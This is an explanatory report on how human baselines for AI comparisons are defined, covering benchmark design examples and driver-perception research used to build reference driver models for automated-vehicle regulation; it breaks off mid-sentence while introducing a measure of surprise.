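# Choosing the right human baseline when comparing AI to human performance

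## What a human baseline is

A human baseline is the level of human performance to which an AI system is compared. Researchers and developers rely on one whenever they say a system matches, beats or falls short of people. Most baselines come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Some people take the test, the system takes it too, and researchers compare the scores. A baseline can also be a simulated or hypothetical person. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) surveys how engineers use computer models of a human driver as a reference when they assess automated cars, and some regulations refer to a hypothetical "careful and competent" driver.

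"Superhuman" and "subhuman" mean above and below a human baseline, so neither word means much until the baseline has a name. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In language understanding the bar was a good deal lower. By 2023 the leading systems had outscored the "human" entry on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known benchmark of English comprehension, and the humans behind most of those entries were online pieceworkers. On one task they earned about $3.60 an hour, as Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found when they traced the scores back to their origins in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

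Five things fix a baseline:

- the *reference population*, meaning the group of people whose performance the figure should represent;
- the *summary statistic*, the single figure that stands for all their results, such as the mean, the median or the best score;
- the *task*, down to the particular test items;
- the *conditions*: how much time people had, which tools, what training, and what reason to try hard;
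- the *scoring measure*, which turns answers or actions into numbers.

Changing any of them can change the measured human performance, and therefore the conclusion of the comparison, even if the AI system stays the same.

### Ten people and one machine

Suppose ten people take a test marked out of 100. They score 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 85 and 95. An AI system scores 72.

| Human figure | Score | The AI system, at 72 |
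|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten | 62.5 | 9.5 ahead |
| Mean of the ten | 63.5 | 8.5 ahead |
| Mean of the top three | 85 | 13 behind |
| Best of the ten | 95 | 23 behind |

The system also beats seven of the ten people individually. A press release that describes it as better than the average person and a critic who describes it as worse than the best people can both be right, because they are using different summary statistics.

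Changing any of the other four parts can also change the comparison. Suppose the test is about tax and only the three highest scorers are accountants. The baseline is 85 if the reference population is accountants and about 54 if it is everyone else. If all ten people get an extra hour, and each gains ten points except the top scorer, who has only five left to gain, the mean rises to 73 and the system falls just below average. If the test is marked pass or fail with a pass mark of 50, the system and eight of the people all get the same result, a pass. If the pass mark is 75, the system fails and three people pass. Changing the task by removing the questions that most people got wrong raises the human mean.

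### The five parts in real comparisons

The reference population is often whoever was easy to recruit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for drawing their samples from graduate students, collaborators and online crowds, then writing "human level" as if the sample represented humanity. It proposes scales based on the world population instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A single paper can also use several populations. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI systems on visual puzzles and games, has three human reference lines: a middling first-time player from the general public, the median of participants from an online recruitment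 site, and the average accuracy of 16 adults who all hold degrees.

Summary statistics vary as much, and some describe no actual person. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at designing machine-learning experiments, at least two experts attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt. Different experts may do best on different tasks, so the full set of baselines can be better than any single expert's results. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score comes from a majority vote among several workers, so it measures the group's performance. On one task, it is a plain average of individual scores. A majority vote can score much higher than the average individual. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. In practice, people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the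 gain is smaller.

People and machines should answer the same questions, but on almost all SuperGLUE tasks the systems answered the whole test set while people answered only a sample, which on one task was 3% of the items. Choosing questions by how well people did on them also affects the baseline. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, had four people try each of 315 candidate questions without tools, and they answered 80.3% correctly. It then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and made further cuts. People scored 90.8% on the 136 remaining questions. Filtering this way is reasonable for a test of things people find easy, but the 90.8% describes people on questions chosen partly because people could answer them.

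Researchers have measured the effect of conditions most carefully, in a study of questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 picture-and-question pairs from ten existing benchmarks, reduced each to a choice between two answers, and varied how people saw them. Participants who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked got 81.0% right. Of 20 AI models given the same items, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second.

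Conditions also include the tools people can use, and a "human" baseline may include help from AI. The human participants in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build working AI agents for businesses, could use an AI coding assistant that ran on the same model as the system they were compared with, so the test compared a model alone with people who had access to that model. The experts in *TasteVal* also had an AI coder, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people had pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator. Pay may matter too. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the $3.60 an hour helps explain why systems did so well against people on that SuperGLUE task, though they did not rerun it at a higher wage.

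The scoring measure is the easiest part of a human baseline to overlook, because percentages look alike even when they measure different things. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, has a human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this means at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, solved each task at least in part. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the set of puzzles used to rank AI systems. The best of the ten test-takers described earlier got 95, but the human score on this measure would be 100% if at least two of them had answered each question correctly.

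### A baseline with all five parts stated

The successor to those puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, comes with an unusually full account of its baseline. The benchmark consists of small video games that arrive without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as reach it. Its makers set out the human testing in ARC Prize Foundation (2026), *ARC-AGI-3*. The reference population is the general public, with ten people trying each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The task is a game that the player has never seen. The conditions are one attempt, a prompt to wind up after 20 minutes and a hard stop at 30, and a fee of $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game solved. The summary statistic is the "upper-median" player on each level, ranked by how few actions the player needed. And the measure is efficiency, squared:

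score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline player finished in 10 actions and the system took 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. (The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot swamp the rest.)

At the launch in March 2026, the foundation announced that humans could solve 100% of the games while leading AI systems scored below 1%. Later models have done far better. The gap at launch was real and very large, but those two figures don't show its size because they use different measures. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people completed every level of each game. The AI figure is squared efficiency, based on the number of actions taken relative to the baseline. A person who finished every level with twice the baseline's number of actions would count as a full success on the human measure but score 25% on the AI measure.

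The full account also shows that the foundation takes the "median" only among people who completed a level. If four of the ten people tested did, the baseline is the third-best of those four, who did better than seven of the ten.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 used to be the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation switched to the median player because it decided that a single unusually efficient run had too much influence. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 8 actions, the median player in 12 and an AI system in 24. The switch raises the system's score on that level from 11% to 25%, even though its moves are the same.

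### How often there is a baseline at all

Most benchmarks for language models have no human comparison. The best count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles that introduced or substantially revised such a benchmark. Asked whether each article presents a human baseline on the task, the reviewers answered yes 146 times (32.4%) and no 305 times. That makes 451 answers for 445 articles, so a few articles must have received more than one, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

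The count covers articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, with three conferences covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. It excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything published after 2024. The criterion was also lenient, since an article needed only to include some human baseline to be marked yes.

In a narrower audit, Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found a human baseline in 49, but 28 of those did not give the number of people tested. Only one of the 101 reports stated a time limit. The missing details may well have been in somebody's notes, but without them readers cannot tell how long people had to answer.

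*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) had already noted the same problem, in a claim of better-than-human image classification that rested on one human annotator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) now provides a template for better reporting, written for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. If such a test has a human baseline, the report should give the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them; the summary statistics, with their uncertainty; any differences between the human test and the AI test; and the time, resources and incentives people had. These items are close to the five parts above.

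### What a baseline is for

People compare AI with human performance for at least five reasons, which are easy to confuse because the result is always a pair of numbers.

One reason to compare an AI system with people is to decide whether it should replace them at a task. The question is then whether the work would be done better or worse, and Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive test scores are no substitute for testing the system in the setting where it will be used.

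Regulators can also use a human baseline to set a legal minimum for how good a system must be before it may operate. That minimum depends partly on how people ought to behave, which a survey of their actual behavior could not establish. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) draws on regulation and highway codes to list ten traits of a careful and competent driver, including anticipation, patience and caution.

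A third use is to track AI progress. Burnell and colleagues propose doing this by placing each AI system within the distribution of human scores on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning.

A human baseline can also help judge danger, meaning whether a model can do something harmful that few people can do now. McCaslin and colleagues, who focus on this use, point out that poorly motivated test-takers produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. That error is on the cautious side, but relying on the same baseline to decide whether to replace staff could be reckless, because it would make the model look more ready than it is.

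Finally, psychologists and some AI researchers compare machines with people to study cognition. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's scores, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's errors, doubts and disagreements. They gave items from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgment to 117 people, whose answers matched the answer key only 69.7% of the time on average. A system with a perfect score on those benchmarks would be well above human level, so it would not be very human-like.

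Driving is the main example in this report because researchers have measured what drivers can and cannot judge, and because automated cars are compared with several different "human drivers". One is the average driver in crash statistics, an average that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out includes bad and drunk drivers. Another is the careful and competent driver described in law. The choice of baseline can matter even when judging a single event, such as a crash in Santa Monica.

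## What drivers can and cannot judge

Whether a driver could have avoided a crash depends partly on what the driver could see, and how early. Drivers have to judge by eye how far away another car is and how fast the gap is closing. Wann (2024), in *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, explains why distance is hard to judge. Comparing the views from the two eyes helps at close range, but people's sensitivity to the difference falls off rapidly beyond about 10 m. The angle at which a driver looks down at an object depends on its distance, but also on the slope of the road and the height of the seat. People are better at judging direction, and they readily notice an object whose image is growing. Researchers call this growth *looming*, and Wann describes it as the main signal that alerts drivers to a possible collision.

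### The geometry of an approaching car

Suppose a car of width W is at a distance D that is much larger than W. The angle it takes up in the driver's view, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), is roughly

visual angle = W ÷ D

A car 1.8 m wide and 100 m away takes up 0.018 radians, or about one degree. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows. Differentiating W ÷ D with respect to time gives the rate of growth:

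looming = W × v ÷ D²

At a closing speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h, or 45 mph), a car 1.8 m wide and 100 m away looms at 1.8 × 20 ÷ 100², or 0.0036 radians per second. Because the distance is squared, looming quadruples each time the distance halves. A car on a collision course therefore hardly seems to grow for most of its approach, then grows rapidly at the end.

Dividing the visual angle by the looming leaves D ÷ v, which is the time-to-collision:

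time-to-collision = visual angle ÷ looming

The width cancels out, and the driver doesn't need to know the distance or the speed. In the example, 0.018 ÷ 0.0036 is 5 seconds, which is how long a car takes to cover 100 m at 20 m/s. Perception researchers call this ratio *tau*. It gives the right answer only if the closing speed stays constant and the object is coming straight at the viewer. The driver also can't use it until the looming is fast enough to see.

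### How far away an approach becomes visible

The *looming threshold* is the rate of image growth below which a person cannot see that an object is approaching. Setting looming equal to the threshold and solving for distance gives

D = √(W × v ÷ threshold)

Drivers can tell from looming that a vehicle is approaching only once the angle it fills in their view grows fast enough. In *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity*, Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014) drew on laboratory, simulator and road studies to put this threshold at about 0.003 radians per second. Other published values for drivers go up to about 0.006. At 0.003, a driver could first detect the approach of a 1.8 m wide car closing at 20 m/s from about 110 m, when it is 5.5 seconds away. A 0.7 m wide motorcycle at the same speed would have to come within about 68 m,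 or 3.4 seconds. If both were 80 m away, a driver waiting to turn across their path could see from looming that the car was approaching, but not that the motorcycle was.

This is worse in the dark, when a motorcycle may look like little more than a single headlight. For a light 0.2 m across, the formula gives 37 m, or 1.8 seconds. *Judgments of approach speed for motorcycles across different lighting levels* (Gould, Wann and colleagues, 2012) notes that unusually many of the crashes in which a car driver violates a motorcyclist's right of way happen in low light. The study examined how people judge a motorcycle's speed in those conditions, including when the motorcycle has three headlights.

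A higher closing speed makes an approach visible from farther away but leaves the driver less time. If two cars meet head-on at 20 m/s each, the closing speed is 40 m/s, and each driver can see the other car closing from 155 m, with 3.9 seconds left. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, those figures would be 110 m and 5.5 seconds. Very slow approaches can go unnoticed even at close range. Wann describes a driver in a queue of traffic who can name the make and color of the car in front but doesn't notice rolling slowly towards it with the handbrake off. If that car is 4 m from the driver's eyes, the 0.003 threshold corresponds to a speed of under 3 cm per second.

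Mortimer and colleagues also report that crash reconstructions suggest a threshold about ten times larger. They discuss the discrepancy and conclude that 0.003 is the better measure of what people can perceive. For a closing speed of 20 m/s, the choice has these effects:

| Threshold (radians per second) | Car, 1.8 m wide | Motorcycle, 0.7 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 110 m, 5.5 s | 68 m, 3.4 s |
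| 0.006 | 77 m, 3.9 s | 48 m, 2.4 s |
| 0.03 | 35 m, 1.7 s | 22 m, 1.1 s |

These differences are large enough to change how a driver is judged. A driver who approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s, takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 49 m to stop. If the threshold is 0.003, an attentive driver should have stopped with room to spare, but if it is 0.03, they could not have stopped in time.

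### Why a single threshold is too simple

The best evidence on looming detection supports the lower figure, but it is also evidence against a fixed threshold. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues, 2021) recreated an earlier test-track study by Lamble and colleagues. In the earlier study, drivers followed a car at 20 or 40 m and pressed the brake as soon as they saw it coming closer. The lead car slowed gently, at 0.7 m/s², with its brake lights off.

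In the laboratory version, participants looked at a photograph of the back of a car, sized to match one of the two distances. After a random wait of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, the picture started to grow, as if the car were slowing at either 0.7 or 0.35 m/s², and participants pressed a key when they saw it growing. To check for guessing, the researchers included trials in which the picture never grew. These made up one in six trials, and participants pressed the key in 6% of them. Scalp electrodes recorded brain activity throughout. The final data came from 22 people, with an average of 182 trials each.

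A trial ended if looming reached 0.03 radians per second before the participant responded. That happened in 8 of 5,000 trials, a count that includes three people whom the final analysis left out. So people who are watching for an approach nearly always see it well before looming reaches the crash-reconstruction figure. That figure is probably higher because a reconstruction shows when a driver acted, which may be some time after the approach became visible, and because it covers drivers who crashed.

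The rate of looming at which people responded also varied with the situation. Average response times ranged from 1.1 seconds when the photograph grew fastest to 2.4 seconds when it grew slowest. Putting those times into the looming formula gives rates of roughly 0.004 and 0.001 radians per second, a fourfold difference for the same people looking at the same photograph. Lamble's drivers also detected the approach at a lower rate of looming when the car was farther away.

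Markkula and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain adds up looming over time, with some random noise, and the person responds once the total is large enough. A small amount of looming over a long period can add up to as much as a large amount over a short one. As the model predicts, people responded to slow approaches later, but at a lower rate of looming. A fixed threshold set at the average rate predicted responses too early for fast approaches and too late for slow ones. The researchers warn that such errors can reach several seconds.

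The brain recordings broadly fit this account. Earlier studies had linked a rising voltage towards the back of the head to gathering evidence for a decision. In this experiment, the voltage began to rise less than half a second before the key press in every condition, even when people took more than two seconds to respond. The accumulation model predicted the time of that rise better than the threshold model did. The researchers suggest that one process in the brain adds up the looming, and a second, faster process then turns the result into a response. They had not predicted this pattern, so the two-stage idea is still a hypothesis.

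Accumulation models have a good but imperfect record in wider traffic research. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that use them to explain braking, crossing, overtaking and similar decisions. Several direct comparisons favored accumulation over fixed thresholds or fixed delays, but not all did, and researchers had tested most of the models only on the data used to fit them.

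The 110 m figure is therefore a rough estimate. For a car closing at 20 m/s, threshold rates of 0.001 to 0.004 correspond to distances of 190 m down to 95 m. Markkula and colleagues advise against using a fixed threshold in road safety, including in court, where experts use one to argue whether an attentive driver should have avoided a crash. Some computer models of a human driver also contain a looming threshold, and an error in it makes the baseline wrong too.

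Participants in these experiments also had little else to do, and real drivers usually notice an approach later. Weaver, DeLucia and Jupe (2021) ran two driving-simulator experiments that measured when drivers noticed they were closing on a vehicle and, separately, when they saw an immediate hazard. Both came later in complex road scenes than in simple ones, but only at closing speeds of 30 mph or more. A task that imitated a phone conversation made drivers see the immediate hazard later, but only when the driving was easy.

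### Judging when something will arrive

Seeing that a car is approaching is easier than judging when it will arrive. In the standard test, people watch an approaching object that is hidden before it reaches them, then press a button when they think it would have arrived. Schiff and Oldak ran this test with filmed vehicles in 1990. According to *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* (Silva, Lamas and colleagues, 2017), people pressed too early by 20% to 40% of the true time. A car 5 seconds away would seem to be 3 to 4 seconds away. When people could only hear the vehicle, they pressed even earlier.

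For someone deciding whether to cross a road, this error is on the safe side, and some researchers regard it as an adaptation that leaves time to act. But it isn't a fixed property of human vision. Silva and colleagues cite experiments in which people had both looming cues and depth cues from two eyes, and their estimates were only 1.3% to 2.7% early. Since those depth cues fade beyond about 10 m, we can infer little from these results about how accurately people judge a car 100 m away.

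Size, speed and loudness also bias these judgments. *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation* (DeLucia, Oberfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 older adults at the side of a road in virtual reality. Half had macular degeneration, which damages central vision. A small car or a truck approached at 20 to 60 km/h for three seconds, then vanished 1.1 to 5.7 seconds before it would have arrived. Participants could see it, hear it or both.

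When people could only see the approaching vehicle, they judged the truck to arrive sooner than the car. At the same true time-to-collision, they also judged faster vehicles, which can do more harm, to arrive later than slower ones. This is probably because a fast vehicle five seconds away is farther off than a slow one, and people judge arrival partly by distance. Looming, the rate at which a vehicle's image grows, doesn't correct the mistake, because at a given time-to-collision it is lower for a faster vehicle. For a 1.8 m wide car five seconds away, looming is 0.0036 radians per second if the car is closing at 20 m/s, but 0.0024 at 30 m/s, which is below the usual threshold for noticing it.

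Participants judged that louder vehicles would arrive sooner than quieter ones. Adding sound to sight did not make them more accurate overall, and their average error was slightly larger than with sight alone. Participants with macular degeneration had similar average errors to the other group, but relied more on the vehicle's distance and apparent size. All the participants were older adults judging traffic as pedestrians, so the exact figures may not hold for drivers.

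People are least safe when the approaching object speeds up. Leblond, Baurès and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual estimation of Time-to-contact*, asked 20 students to judge when a simulated ball moving down a corridor would reach them. The ball approached for two seconds, then disappeared 0.75 to 3 seconds before it would have arrived. When the ball moved at constant speed, the students responded 294 milliseconds too early on average. When it accelerated, they responded 133 milliseconds too late, or 270 milliseconds too late with sight alone. These errors persisted even though the students learned after every trial how far off they had been.

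The usual explanation is that people judge arrival as if the speed will stay the same. If a car 60 m away is approaching at 15 m/s and starts to accelerate at 3 m/s², someone who assumes a constant speed expects it in 4 seconds, but it arrives in about 3.1. Engine noise can help. Leblond and colleagues describe an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which participants judged the arrival of accelerating cars more accurately if the cars had combustion engines, whose sound changes clearly with speed. Participants expected accelerating electric cars to arrive later than they did, even when the cars played an artificial warning sound. At constant speed, the type of car made no difference.

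### Recognizing a hazard at a glance

None of these experiments required people to work out what they were looking at, which drivers do very quickly. MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment in which 49 people watched snippets of dashcam video, some ordinary and some with a hazard such as a moose running into the road or a truck toppling over. Bursts of visual noise before and after each snippet controlled how long participants saw the scene. They pressed a brake pedal if they saw a hazard and the accelerator if they did not. The next snippet was slightly longer after a wrong answer and shorter after a right one.

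Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed to see the road for 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard, and those aged 55 to 69 needed 403 milliseconds. In a second test, participants turned a toy wheel to show whether they would steer left or right around the hazard. The younger group needed 388 milliseconds for this and the older group needed 605. Participants did not know what kind of scene was coming, so they had to recognize the road, the other vehicles and the hazard from a single glimpse.

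These figures measure how much people needed to see, not their reaction times, despite the headline. They leave out the time to look up from a phone, move a foot or turn a wheel. MIT News, citing other studies, reports that drivers with their eyes on the road take about 1.5 seconds to physically avoid a hazard after detecting it. Using 220 milliseconds as a human driver's response time would set a standard that no driver could meet.

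Seeing a hazard quickly is also only part of dealing with it. Several studies have found that young novices spot hazards on video about as soon as experienced drivers do but then take longer to respond, according to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* (2019). The same paper cites evidence that people respond faster to hazards they rate as riskier. Experience seems to help mainly with judging which things in view are dangerous. Hazard perception, which includes understanding a hazard and anticipating how it will move, is the only driving skill that researchers have consistently linked to crashes, according to *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* (2023).

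### Reading what other people are about to do

Wann's account of what human drivers do well centers on anticipation. Wann argues that two systems in the brain work side by side. One responds to looming and prepares an action, and the other identifies objects. The first can act before the second has finished, as when someone raises a hand to shield their face and only afterwards realizes what was flying at them. In ordinary traffic, though, drivers identify an object at about the same time as they notice it getting closer.

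Recognizing what is ahead matters most on crowded streets. Wann describes a narrow city road with planting tubs sticking out on one side and a pedestrian with a child's buggy on the other. A driver may have to pass within a few centimeters of the tubs but would never pass that close to the buggy. Measuring the gaps would not distinguish the two. Recognition also matters with cyclists, who may be commuters in flapping coats, racers crouched over the handlebars, people on low recumbent bikes or parents towing children in a cloth-covered trailer. A driver who is unsure what is ahead can look straight at it and identify it with the sharp center of the visual field.

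Drivers also make assumptions about what people will do. In Wann's main example, a young child is near the edge of the sidewalk. If the child is holding a parent's hand, an attentive driver carries on. If the child has let go and is moving a leg, and the parent is on the phone, the same driver gets ready for an emergency stop. The child's position and speed may be almost identical in both cases. An adult who walks towards the road while staring at a phone, or who sways at the curb without looking at the oncoming cars, should prompt similar caution.

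Drivers signal to each other as well. Where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, one driver slows slightly or waves a hand, and the other goes. If there are queues on both sides, people generally let two or three cars through before taking their turn, though the custom probably varies by place.

The evidence for all this is much thinner than the evidence on looming. Wann's article is a perspective based largely on observation and examples, and Wann acknowledges that there is little research on how drivers read each other's intentions and that they sometimes misread them. Human recognition is also less dependable than the examples suggest, and Wann considers crashes in which a driver "looked but failed to see" a cyclist far too common. It is reasonable to believe that attentive, experienced drivers are good at anticipation, but nobody has a figure for this skill comparable to the 0.003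 radians per second for looming.

### Two tests of the same driver

Put together, the research gives an uneven profile:

| What the driver has to judge | How well drivers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance beyond about 10 m | Poorly | Wann |
| Whether a distant vehicle is closing | Often only in the last few seconds, and later for narrow vehicles | Mortimer and colleagues; Markkula and colleagues |
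| When an object will arrive | Usually too early at constant speed, often too late if it accelerates | Silva and colleagues; Leblond and colleagues |
| Whether a scene contains a hazard | Well, from a glimpse of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds | MIT News |
| What other people are about to do | Probably well when attentive, with few measurements | Wann |

Suppose an examiner shows drivers a busy street and asks how far away an oncoming van is and how fast it is closing. Many of their estimates will be far off. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, will beat nearly all of them, so the human baseline on this test is low. Then the examiner plays a video, stops it just as a child lets go of a parent's hand, and asks what the driver should prepare for. An experienced driver may get this right without being able to give a figure for any distance in the scene. An automated car could do better than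 humans on one test and worse on the other, so its result on one would not predict its result on the other.

Drivers also make up for poor measurement by anticipating. On the road they rarely have to detect a slowing car from looming alone, because it has brake lights and they may have seen the red traffic light beyond it. The experiments removed such clues to isolate what the eye can do. In the case of the child, anticipation shortens the stopping distance. A driver traveling at 13 m/s (about 30 mph) who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 25 m. If the same driver has seen the child let go and has already slowed to 9 m/s, stopping takes 15 m. A baseline made only of looming thresholds and reaction times would leave out this 10 m reduction.

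Anticipation is harder to score than distance estimation. An examiner can check a distance with a tape measure, but the outcome doesn't settle whether a driver was right to slow down. Most children who let go of a parent's hand do not run into the road, and slowing down can be the right decision even when they don't, so somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer. As a reference population, drivers aged 20 to 25 would set a demanding baseline for spotting a hazard in a brief glimpse, but probably an easier one for judging what the hazard will do next.

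## Computer models of an attentive driver

The most direct way to learn whether an attentive person could have avoided a crash would be to put many attentive people through the same situation, but nobody can do that on a real road. A driving simulator is safe, but it can surprise each person only once. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2025) draws on a Canadian simulator study in which cars repeatedly turned into participants' paths at an intersection. Response times and collision rates changed so much after the first encounter that the paper uses only the first. The driver in the original crash is also a poor substitute, because they may have been drunk, sleepy or distracted.

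Engineers use a *reference driver model*, a computer model of a human driver that they run through the same traffic situation as the automated car. They can repeat the same crash thousands of times without the model learning to expect it. The drawback is that the human baseline then depends on someone's choices about how soon the model notices a danger, how long it takes to respond and how hard it brakes.

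### Replaying an event with a different driver

The usual method is *counterfactual simulation*, which replays a real event with one of the drivers replaced. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, used it to test two models that appear in an international regulation. Their events came from naturalistic driving data, recordings of more than 3,000 American volunteers driving on public roads. In each event another car changed lanes abruptly into the space ahead, and the volunteer braked in time. The replay had five steps:

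1. Reconstruct the paths and speeds of both cars from the forward camera, with radar as a check.
2. Remove the volunteer's response, by holding the car's speed constant from the moment it began to slow.
3. Put the model in the driving seat, so that it takes over as soon as it calls for braking.
4. Keep the other car on its recorded path, whatever the model does.
5. Note when the model braked and whether the cars collided.

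The researchers also ran every event with no response. Of the 38 events, 24 ended in a crash, so only those 24 can show whether a model avoids crashes. Engineers assess an automated car by running its software through the same events and comparing the results.

The fourth step is a simplification, because a real driver might notice the car behind and swerve back. The results also depend on the reconstruction. A camera image may be too poor to place the other car exactly, and the volunteer may have braked for something else.

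### The two drivers in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on highways. It deals with three dangerous situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Simulations classify versions of each situation as preventable or unpreventable, according to whether a "competent and careful" human driver could avoid the crash. The system must avoid the preventable crashes, and UNECE expects systems to avoid some of the others too.

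The regulation offers two models of this driver as guidance, and in both the driver can respond only by braking. The first model uses fixed thresholds and delays. When another car cuts in, the modeled driver ignores it until its center is more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the time-to-collision is under 2 seconds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

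The delay is 1.15 seconds however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide starts from the center of a lane 3.6 m wide. If it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, its edge has only just crossed the lane marking when the delay ends. At 1.5 m/s, the edge is already 1.2 m into the next lane.

The second model uses *fuzzy logic*, which replaces a sharp line between safe and unsafe with a score from 0 to 1. It first checks whether the other car could get across before the automated car has passed it:

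sideways gap ÷ sideways speed < (gap ahead + both car lengths) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 seconds

If so, the model calculates two scores, one for driving too close to stop safely if the other car brakes hard and one for an imminent collision. The first score can trigger braking of up to 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as comfortable, and the second can raise it to 6 m/s². Braking starts 0.75 seconds after the model identifies the risk.

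The two models can give opposite results. Suppose an automated car is traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 m behind a car in the next lane that is traveling at 17 m/s. Both are 4.5 m long, the sideways gap is 1.8 m, and the other car is drifting closer at 0.3 m/s. The sideways gap would close in 6 seconds, less than the 6.2 seconds on the right-hand side of the formula, so the second model detects a risk. The first of its scores is already 1, and it brakes at 4 m/s². The first model does nothing. The drift may still be within its 0.375 m allowance, and the time-to-collision is 5 seconds.

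### How the regulation's models did on real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran both models through the 38 near-crashes:

| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
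| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model never braked in four of the events, none of which ended in a crash, so its percentage and median are based on the other 34. In all three of its crashes, the other car was moving sideways fast, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. Most of the human drivers braked before the other car reached the lane marking, as one would expect if they were anticipating its movement.

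The human drivers had no crashes partly because the study used only events in which the driver had avoided one. This effect is probably small, since 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The effects of other selection criteria are harder to judge. Events were flagged mainly for harsh braking or swerving, which would miss drivers who had slowed down early. The study also excluded events in which distraction contributed, and two-thirds of the drivers in the final sample were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think that, on balance, the sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones. If they are right, a careful driver should have braked earlier than the people in the sample, whereas the first model braked later than they did.

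The second model made the opposite error. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. The only earlier assessment Olleja and colleagues could find was *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), by Mattas and colleagues, who developed the second model. In that study, which used everyday highway traffic, the model also braked often for cars that never left their lane.

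Each error changes what the regulation requires of an automated car. If the modelled driver is too slow, the regulation counts some crashes that people could avoid as unpreventable, and a system can pass despite having them. If the modelled driver is too cautious, the standard may require more than a careful person could do. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that wanders slightly in its lane and, a second or two later, swerves out of it. The second model has already slowed because of the wandering, so it avoids a crash that a careful driver might not. Some people may want automated cars to meet that standard, even though it would no longer be a human baseline.

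### Starting the clock at surprise

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, has built its own model, called NIEON (short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). It differs from the first model in Regulation 157 mainly in that its response time depends on the situation.

In a laboratory, an experimenter sounds a tone or turns on a brake light and measures the response from that moment. Traffic often has no such obvious starting point. A car might wait at a side road in plain view for ten seconds, creep forward and then pull out. If response time is measured from when the car becomes visible, even the most alert driver takes more than ten seconds to respond. NIEON measures response time from when the car does something that the driver did not expect.

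A driver also responds sooner when the car ahead suddenly brakes hard than when it slows gradually. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that models with a fixed response time therefore tend to make people look too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones. The laboratory work on looming found a similar pattern.

Surprise has a standard mathematical definition, which Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, applied to road traffic:

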